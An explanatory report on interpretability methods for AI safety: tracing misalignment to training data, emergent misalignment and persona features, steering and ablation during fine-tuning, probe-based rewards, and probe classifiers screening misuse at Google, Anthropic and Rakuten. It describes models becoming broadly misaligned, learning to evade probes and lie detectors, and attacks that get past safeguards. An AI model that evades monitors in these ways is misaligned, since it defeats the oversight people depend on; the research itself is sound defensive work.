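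Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced malicious answers in every case, and the full method did better than standard influence functions. The shortcuts were competitive when the training data, such as bad medical advice, resembled the malicious behaviour being tested. The fastest shortcut sometimes failed completely on mathematics problems with wrong solutions.

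They also tried a real dataset of assistant conversations, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Training on all of it raised a model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its score for malice from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the fastest shortcut ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and a malice score of 0.8, which is less than two points lower on a 100-point scale. Some of that reduction may come from training on less data, since Kowal and colleagues found that malice rose with the amount of data.

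### No recorded change to OLMo

In September, Ai2 (2026) published its own account of Goodfire's work, confirming that the researchers traced part of the loss of safeguards to individual Dolci pairs and tested repairs. Neither Ai2 nor Goodfire reports that Ai2 corrected Dolci, changed its training recipe or released a repaired OLMo model. The repairs to OLMo 2 and to models trained on Dolci are therefore research demonstrations.

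Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells these tools as part of Silico, its platform for companies that train models. It invites readers of its account of the Dolci study to sign up for access. Still, the link between the finding and the repair is well documented, because the same researchers found the pairs, edited the data and measured the retrained models.

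## Acting on internal directions during fine-tuning

The repairs to OLMo's preference data mostly changed which examples a model learned from, or how much it learned from each. Developers can also leave the training data unchanged and alter the model's activations during training. Researchers have tested this approach mainly on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault makes it behave badly in general.

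### A narrow fault with broad effects

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

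When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The model had apparently learned less from the code itself than from what the code implied about its author. Nadaf did not find this contrast in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, which rarely gave misaligned answers after either kind of training.

### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

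At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on insecure code and on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset produced emergent misalignment. They then compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions of the model on 44 prompts that can elicit malicious answers, and record the features.
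2. Rank the 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while at most 10% of answers are incoherent.
4. Read the texts on which those ten features are most active.

The strongest feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks in which a model is asked to play a persona. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Many of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire.

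Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including bad ones. Strengthening a whole character is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but that character also misbehaves on other topics. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and retrieved stories about villains and domination.

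Behavioural evidence also pointed towards personas. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. Someone could have formed the same hypothesis from the outputs alone, but these mentions could not test it as the steering experiments did.

The feature also revealed a risk in the training data before tests detected misalignment in the model. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Their tests detected misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature became clearly more active at 5%, when the tests still measured 0% misalignment. Reviewers who read a sample of the data might have found the same risk if they could recognise subtly wrong health advice.

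A small amount of further fine-tuning repaired the model that had been trained on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Neither repair required access to the model's activations, and a customer with ordinary fine-tuning access could have done the same.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly simple case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, an automatic grader could detect it, and the fine-tuning was short. They found that the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that rose most when they used the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 test prompts. A developer might therefore notice it without knowing what to test for, but would still have to recognise which of those 100 features mattered.

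### How persona vectors work

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as malice or sycophancy. The developer chooses the trait first, so there is no need to search through millions of features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that an automatic procedure can extract the vector from nothing more than a description of the trait in words. For malice, it works as follows:

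1. Write one system prompt (standing instructions for the model) that asks for evil behaviour and one that asks for helpful behaviour.
2. Have the model answer the same N questions under each prompt, and use another model to discard answers that don't show the intended behaviour.
3. At a chosen layer, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtract the helpful average from the evil one.

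The result is:

e = (1/N) Σ h_evil(q_i) − (1/N) Σ h_helpful(q_i)

Here h_evil(q_i) is the average activation over the evil answer to question i, and h_helpful(q_i) is the same for the helpful answer.

A developer can use the vector to score training data before fine-tuning. The score, which Kowal and colleagues later reused as a shortcut, is e · (a_train − a_own). If the reply in the data lies at 4 along the evil direction and the model's own reply lies at 1, the example scores 3 and is likely to push the model towards malice. Subtracting the model's own reading matters because some prompts, such as requests for a villain's speech, produce high readings whatever the training data contains.

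A developer can also add the vector to the model's activations during training, a method called preventative steering. Developers can add an evil vector this way to prevent evil behaviour. Suppose a model fits a set of bad advice best when its activations lie 3 units further along the evil direction than usual. In ordinary training, the weights change until they produce this shift, and the change affects every topic. If the developer adds the 3 units instead, training doesn't push the weights to produce them. After training, the developer stops adding the vector, and the model's activations return to their usual place.

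Steering a model away from the persona direction during training can increase misalignment. Nadaf cites a 2026 experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which misalignment rose from 24% to 51% in a 7-billion-parameter model, apparently because training had adjusted the weights to compensate for the steering. The experiment used only one training run for each condition.

### Results and costs of preventative steering

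Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested preventative steering independently in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. Steering reduced misaligned answers to general questions by an average of 96.6%. The table shows their results for medical advice. The bad advice stands in for whatever a developer wants to teach, so an ideal defence would leave the last column unchanged.

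| Defence during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 11.21% | 51.73% |
| Preventative steering | 0.17% | 1.88% | 29.67% |
| Penalty for changing output probabilities | 1.58% | 0.54% | 35.77% |
| Instruction to be evil | 9.75% | 4.75% | 52.47% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.48% | 10.62% | 52.35% |

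Preventative steering was the most effective defence here, but it also made the model learn its narrow task less well. It interfered little with learning on harmless tasks. The steered model learned an artificial form of algebra about as well as an unsteered one, and it answered 48.8% of questions in Faroese correctly, compared with 41.6% without steering.

In reinforcement learning, however, steering prevented the model from improving. Training without steering raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%. With weak steering towards evil, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and with stronger steering it fell to 38.3%. This is probably because the model writes the answers it learns from in reinforcement learning, so steering also worsens its training data. This is a serious limitation because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

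*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports weaker suppression than Kaczér and colleagues found. Fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait made models show it in 89% to 100% of answers, and preventative steering only partly reduced that. The steering kept answers coherent and mostly improved scores on safety tests, except for sycophancy in a Llama model. The results may differ because this training data taught the unwanted trait directly, whereas in the earlier tests the trait was a side effect of learning something else.

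The table's last two rows show what a developer can do without intervening on the activations. The instruction to be evil is a form of inoculation prompting, which Bhalla and colleagues also tried on preference data. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially lowered emergent misalignment in three settings. Kaczér and colleagues found it effective in a 32-billion-parameter model but much less so in the smaller one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that the bad behaviour can return when a later prompt resembles the one from training.

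Kaczér and colleagues selected the safe examples from a set of ordinary conversations. They picked those to which an aligned model assigned a much higher probability than misaligned models did, and added 5% to the training data. This requires output probabilities but no activations. It reduced misalignment by 94.3% on average, almost as much as steering, without reducing performance on the narrow task. The answers were less coherent than with steering, but Kaczér and colleagues judge it the best method overall. Their results are therefore good evidence that steering works, but weaker evidence that a developer needs it.

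### Removing a concept while the model learns

Casademunt and colleagues proposed another approach in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). It removes an unwanted direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model can't use that direction to fit the data. Researchers find candidate directions with an SAE or with principal component analysis (PCA), which extracts the main directions of variation in a set of activations. They inspect the candidates, choose the ones related to the unwanted concept, and project them out:

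h′ = h − V Vᵀ h

Each column of V is one unwanted direction, with length 1 and at right angles to the others. If h is (3, 4) and the only unwanted direction is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). After training, the developer stops applying the projection.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) gives CAFT's published results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. After ordinary training on insecure code, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. CAFT reduced this to 0.5% with PCA and 2.4% with an SAE. It also weakened what the training was meant to teach, which was writing code with vulnerabilities. The share of vulnerable code was 93.9% after ordinary training, 84.8% with PCA and 87.3% with an SAE, compared with 39.9% before fine-tuning.

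Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that CAFT removes too much, because a model may also need the direction for legitimate parts of a task. Their alternative, GRASP, leaves the activations alone and restricts how the weights can change. They fine-tune the model once, find the strongest single component uvᵀ of the change in each weight matrix, discard that model and train again. During the second training, they remove the component from each gradient g:

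g′ = g − (uᵀ g v) uvᵀ

With GRASP, the coding model gave no misaligned answers and still wrote vulnerable code 92.3% of the time. The method doesn't require anyone to label a concept in advance, but it assumes that the unwanted trait is the strongest consistent pattern in the weight change, which may not hold when the task is simple.

Nadaf tested whether personas cause emergent misalignment. He extracted a small set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training, then projected them out while the model learned from bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%, so the drop depended on which directions were removed. Removing the persona directions only after training, while the model generated answers, eliminated about a third of the misalignment.

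The method had a severe drawback, since the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. Nadaf points out that his measure of this skill uses the same alignment scores as his measure of misalignment, so the two results aren't independent. Giving reckless advice may also be part of the persona, in which case no method could fully separate them.

Nadaf also removed the persona directions from the weight gradients, but this had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the removal. GRASP may have succeeded where this failed because it takes its directions from the weight changes that fine-tuning produces, while Nadaf's came from activations. A direction that represents a concept well in the activations may bear little relation to how training changes the weights to encode that concept.

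### When the misalignment comes back

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised specific features instead of removing directions. They used a comparison like OpenAI's to choose 20 SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B, and then added a penalty to the ordinary training loss. For features that rise with misalignment, it is:

L = L_ordinary + λ Σ_k max(0, z_k − z_k,original)²

Here z_k is the activation of feature k, and z_k,original is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature above its original level. A matching term penalizes features that fall below their original level.

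The penalty reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu had chosen using a dataset of bad financial advice also worked for the other kinds of data. The method gave a better balance between safety and task performance than preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

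These results are for one pass through the training data. With more passes, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers, which the penalty didn't cover, so it didn't depend on changes to those layers. They then repeated their search on the misaligned model and found new features in the same layer that could control the behaviour. Penalising these as well kept misalignment lower, so the model had apparently come to represent what the penalty was supposed to block in another way.

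### Probe readings as a reward

Probes can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* makes a general case for guiding training with interpretability, on the grounds that developers otherwise find out what a training run taught only afterwards. In the company's main experiment of this kind, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false claims:

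1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's text, and another estimates the chance that each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model sees it again in a separate context and chooses to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A further probe estimates whether the retraction or correction resolves the error.
4. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for readability and relevance, which the original model gives in text.

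Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with access to web search, produced the labels used to train the probes. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost about $344,000; the probes cost about $3,800.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims, most of which depends on keeping the probes running after training. The trained model on its own made only 10% fewer false claims. Inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it made the rest of the answer more careful, which accounted for another 35 percentage points. The corrections themselves accounted for the last 13. The 58% figure also relies on generating 32 candidate corrections and using the probes to choose among them.

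The training had few side effects. The model made as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by no more than one point.

Prasad and colleagues also compared the probes with Gemma's own written ratings of its corrections. When each method was used to choose among 256 candidates, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. The activations therefore contained information that was missing from the written ratings. But only the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, which may explain part of their advantage. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

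### Whether training spoils the reading

A probe's score for deception can fall because the model deceives less, or because it represents deception in a way the probe can't detect. Training that rewards a low score favours both outcomes. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes the objection that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. A comment on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that interpretability should be kept out of training and used only to test alignment, so that a good result remains evidence that the model is aligned.

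One response is to read activations from a model that isn't being trained. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of Gemma that read the trained model's text, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations, although it could still have learned to write text that fooled the probe. After training, the probes chose corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues checked this in a single training run and acknowledge that longer training might change the result.

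How a developer uses a probe's score also matters. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried two methods on Gemma-3-1B. In the first, a probe ranked five candidate replies to each prompt, and the model learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO) to prefer the least toxic to the most toxic. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and probes that had played no part in training still detected toxicity with an AUC of 0.938. When a text classifier ranked the replies instead, toxic replies fell slightly further, to 11%, but the probes' AUC was only 0.866.

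Their other method added the probe's score directly to the training loss, so that gradient descent could lower the score by changing the model's activations. This worked less well. Training on toxic comments raised the rate of toxic replies to 38% without the penalty and 35% with it. The AUC of the training probes fell from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, but new probes trained afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. Wehner and Fritz warn that their results are noisy and come from one run.

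Other work gives the objection mixed support. Wehner and Fritz cite a 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner, who found that models learned to evade simple linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that more robustly designed probes resisted this. They also cite Cundy and Gleave, who found that training with a lie detector can produce either honesty or better evasion, depending on the set-up. *BLOCK-EM* also supports the objection, since misalignment returned and the penalised features no longer captured it.

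Leaving a probe out of training doesn't guarantee it stays accurate either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning never used the probes, yet their average AUC on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376, worse than guessing. The paper also argues that some apparent failures of this kind have another cause. If the model gives the true answer in every example used to train a probe, but only because its instructions require that answer, the probe may learn to detect the required answer instead of the true one.

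The experiments so far suggest that training is less likely to spoil a probe when the gradient doesn't pass through the probe's reading, and more likely to when training runs longer. But the experiments mostly concern toxicity and factual errors, which researchers can check from the text. Researchers may not be able to check for deception this way, so a spoiled probe would be more harmful there and harder to notice.

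### Use by developers

None of these studies reports that a developer used its method on a released model. The experiments used open models or experimental versions of OpenAI's models. *Conditional misalignment* does not test preventative steering because the technique is not commonly part of production post-training. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on such methods but describes them as "a massive pain" to use in current frontier training systems. Developers rarely publish their full training recipes, so some may use these methods without saying so.

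## Probes that screen requests in live services

Training on activations seems to be rare in production, but probes that screen requests already run in products from Google, Anthropic and the Japanese company Rakuten. At Google and Anthropic, the probe reads the model's activations as it handles a request and estimates whether the user is attempting misuse, such as a cyberattack. If misuse seems likely, the service can refuse, run a second check or switch to a weaker model.

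The usual alternative to a probe is to have a second language model read every request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the first model has already produced. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small language model, Gemma 3 4B.

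Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard for any classifier to identify because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

### How a probe scores a long prompt

The simplest design scores every token and takes the average:

f = (1/n) Σ_j w · x_j

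Here x_j is the activation at token j in a layer halfway through the model, w is the learned direction, and n is the number of tokens. The probe flags the prompt if f exceeds a chosen threshold.

An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives y_j, and then computes:

f = Σ_h [ Σ_j e^(q_h · y_j) (v_h · y_j) / Σ_j e^(q_h · y_j) ]

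Each head h has two learned vectors. The vector q_h sets how much weight a token gets, and v_h scores how suspicious the token is.

Both designs can miss a short attack in a long prompt, because thousands of harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a design called MultiMax, which keeps only the most suspicious token for each head:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

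They also tried a compromise, the max of rolling means, which takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. They selected this rolling probe for further experiments.

Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that each score 10, every other token scores −1, and a single-head attention probe gives each attack token 148 (e^5) times the weight of any other token. The table shows the resulting scores for a short prompt and a very long one, each containing the attack.

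| Probe | Prompt of 500 tokens | Prompt of 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 9.37 | −0.91 |
| MultiMax | 10 | 10 |
| Rolling | 10 | 10 |

In the long prompt, the attack tokens receive less than 1% of the attention probe's total weight, even though each receives much more weight than an ordinary token. For the attack tokens to receive half the total, each would need about 18,000 times the weight of an ordinary token.

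MultiMax has the opposite weakness. If a single harmless token in a long prompt scores 10, MultiMax gives the prompt the same score as a real attack. The rolling probe, with equal weights inside its window, would give the prompt only 0.1 because the other nine tokens lower the average.

The researchers also ran an automated search with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at variants of MultiMax without being given that design. This supports using a maximum rather than an average, although the search optimised partly on long prompts, which the other probes never saw in training.

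### Results on cyberattack requests

The training set had only 3,175 prompts, none of them long. The test prompts were deliberately different, and included ordinary coding requests, legitimate security questions, conversations that turned malicious over several turns, and long prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. The researchers made the long prompts by combining short requests with large amounts of public code.

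The researchers combined the error rates on these datasets into a weighted average to compare classifiers on one scale. False alarms on ordinary requests have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. They chose these weights because real attacks are rare and a service must avoid blocking many ordinary users.

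| Classifier | False alarms, short coding requests | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 2.21% |
| Rolling probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
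| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 3.71% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
| Average (linear) probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |

The linear probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks, and the rolling probe missed 3.03%. The attention probe was nearly as bad as the linear one on long attacks but did well on short ones, which fits the arithmetic above. MultiMax caught almost every long attack but raised false alarms on 7.76% of harmless long prompts. These percentages may rest on few examples, because most of the long-attack figures are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, although the paper lists 1,718.

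The linear probe may also be weaker than it needed to be. On 12 public datasets, a linear probe trained the same way had a median AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for a standard logistic regression in earlier work. The researchers attribute the gap to settings they had tuned for larger probes. Better settings might help on short prompts, but they would not remove the dilution in long ones.

Training the attention probe on long prompts also fixes it. This reduced its misses on long attacks to 1.34% and its weighted error to 2.38%, slightly better than the rolling probe. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory.

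In the paper's main results, one version of the rolling probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, which is worse than both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the paper's text says this version outperforms all the language models. The rolling and attention probes beat Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three models, but the MultiMax and linear probes did worse.

The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. Kramár and colleagues first gave them a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through. Under the original weights, the rolling probe comes out ahead at 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. This is partly because a probe's threshold can be reset for any set of weights, whereas the language models answered yes or no to a fixed question. A company that cares mainly about not annoying users would prefer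 the probe, while one that cares more about stopping attacks would prefer Flash if cost didn't matter.

None of these classifiers reliably catches attacks designed to evade it. Flash missed 20.65% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them, and the rolling probe missed 42.46%. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and cite work suggesting that a significant reduction may be impossible.

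### Sending uncertain requests to a language model

A cascade uses a classifier that needs little compute for easy cases and one that needs more for the rest. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The service accepts a request that scores below the lower threshold, flags one that scores above the upper threshold and sends anything in between to a language model, whose answer is final.

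The rolling probe needs a second check because it raises so many false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million short requests, of which 100 are attacks. At the error rates in the table, the probe alone would catch about 91 of the attacks but also flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 78 would be correct. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because the harmless short prompts in the test were all about coding, which is closer to hacking than most requests are.

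Flash would raise about 3,000 false alarms, but it would have to read all one million requests. The cascade with the lowest error sends it about 8% of them, or 80,000. If Flash's mistakes were spread evenly, it would wrongly flag 0.3% of those, or 240. The uncertain requests are harder than average, so the true number would be higher, but it couldn't exceed the 3,000 Flash would wrongly flag if it read every request. The cascade's total also includes the harmless requests that the probe confidently flags. The paper doesn't report how many there are, so the total can't be calculated.

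The paper gives several cost figures that are easy to confuse:

- A probe on its own costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model that reads every request.
- A cascade of a probe and Flash has a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. If every call cost the same, this would mean about 20,000 calls per million requests.
- The cascade with the lowest error sends 8% of requests to Flash, according to the main text. This would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash for everything. An appendix gives about 3% for what appears to be the same cascade, or 30,000 calls.

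All of these percentages come from test data, which contains far more attacks than live traffic, so a real service might send a different share of its requests to the second stage.

Beyond the best point, sending more requests to Flash increased the error. The probe and Flash make different mistakes, so the probe's confident classifications correct some of Flash's errors. But the gain in accuracy is much less well established than the saving in cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers drew the curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which may make the cascade look slightly better than it is.

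Kramár and colleagues say these findings "informed" the deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses, and they thank the Google team that added the probes. This deployed change clearly depends on the model's internals, because the probes can't work without activations. But the paper doesn't specify which design Google adopted, what happens to a flagged request or how many requests the probes flag. It also concerns Gemini 2.5 and dates from January 2026, so it isn't evidence about the safeguards on Gemini 4.

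### From cheap monitors to Claude's safeguards

Anthropic has published more about its live system, including how the design changed. Its first classifiers of this kind were language models separate from Claude that read the user's prompt and Claude's answer. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

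Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for cheaper monitors. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. They then kept the same probe but changed how it combined the scores s_t of individual tokens:

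m_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · m_(t−1)

This is a moving average in which each token counts half as much as the one after it, and the final score is the highest value m_t reaches. The new probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% to 9% of the main model's computation. As the first stage of a cascade, it cut computation by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. These computation figures are illustrative because Anthropic kept the real ones confidential.

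The moving average only partly solved the problem of long prompts. In the later DeepMind tests, a probe that used one missed 1.73% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not test their probes against attacks aimed directly at the probes. They warned that a cascade might give attackers an easier target, because a request that gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one.

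The 2026 system by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues monitors Claude's answer as the model writes it, and its probe uses the activations of every layer. Their training data has one label for each complete exchange, which creates a difficulty, since a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the opening a low score. They therefore weighted the loss at each token:

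L = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, σ(z_t)), with w_t = e^(z_t) / Σ_s e^(z_s)

Here z_t is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, y is the label for the whole exchange, and ℓ is the usual classification loss. If the probe gives −4 at one point in the opening of a harmful exchange and 2 at one point in the harmful part, the two weights are about 0.002 and 0.998, so the low score at the start adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts the most weight on the points the probe wrongly scores as harmful, which discourages false alarms.

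On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get past safeguards, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Averaging the two scores worked better than either alone.

In the resulting system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares this system with the three that Anthropic's researchers had tried before. A high-risk vulnerability is a strategy that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

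| System | Added computation, relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

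The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduced the computation added by screening, by a factor of about eight compared with the cascade without a probe and about 40 compared with the single classifier. According to Anthropic, screening now adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The refusal rate improved less than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The announcement describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the starting figure comes from the 2025 paper. When the researchers rebuilt that older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of live requests. The final system sends about 5.5% of requests to the second stage and refuses about 0.05%, while the earlier cascade, which had no probe, refused 0.036%.

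The gain in security is also uncertain. People trying to break the final system found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found between one and two at the rate for the cascade without a probe, so one case is too few to show that the probe made the system safer. Nobody in this test found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such strategies for the cascade without a probe, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

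The evidence that probes were deployed gets stronger over time. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the cascade without a probe as the production system and probes as something the researchers explored. The January 2026 version reports a month of "shadow deployment" on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a term that usually means running a system on real traffic without letting it act. Anthropic's announcement calls this month just "deployment".

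By June 2026, the probe was part of a released product, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's system card, the probe uses the model's activations to screen all traffic for cyber misuse and passes suspicious cases to a language-model classifier. The system uses both results to determine whether to flag a request. On most interfaces, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on browser software, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The change is well documented because Anthropic identifies the product, the probe's role and what happens to flagged requests.

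Screening that takes little compute lets a developer check every request, but the developer still has to decide how strict to be. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist at Understanding AI describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" and getting an answer from the weaker model. The next day, the question worked normally. Anthropic writes that it deliberately started with a very broad biology classifier to avoid delaying the release. The mistake may not have involved a probe, since the system card describes the two-stage design only for cyber misuse.

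Attackers also kept finding gaps. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block it, but argued that the method had exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic designed the safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September, to block the same risky exchanges as before, but to let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. These changes show that the safeguard needs regular repair, just as a text-only filter would.

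### Filtering personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten uses probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. The company wanted to remove this information before sending the messages to outside model providers, without training a filter on its customers' real data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which staff from both companies wrote, describes the solution.

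The filter runs each message through a separate small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and never uses that model's written output. It works in four steps:

1. Split the message into sections of at most 128 tokens.
2. Record the activation at each token in a middle layer.
3. Convert the activation into sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.
4. Have a random forest, a standard classifier made of many decision trees, label the token as one of four kinds of personal data or as none.

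The researchers trained the classifier on synthetic English and Japanese messages and tested it on real ones. Probes on SAE features lost less accuracy when applied to real messages than probes on raw activations did. This was surprising because earlier comparisons, including one at Google DeepMind, had mostly found no such advantage. Goodfire suggests several explanations, including the large gap between synthetic and real messages and the use of Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support.

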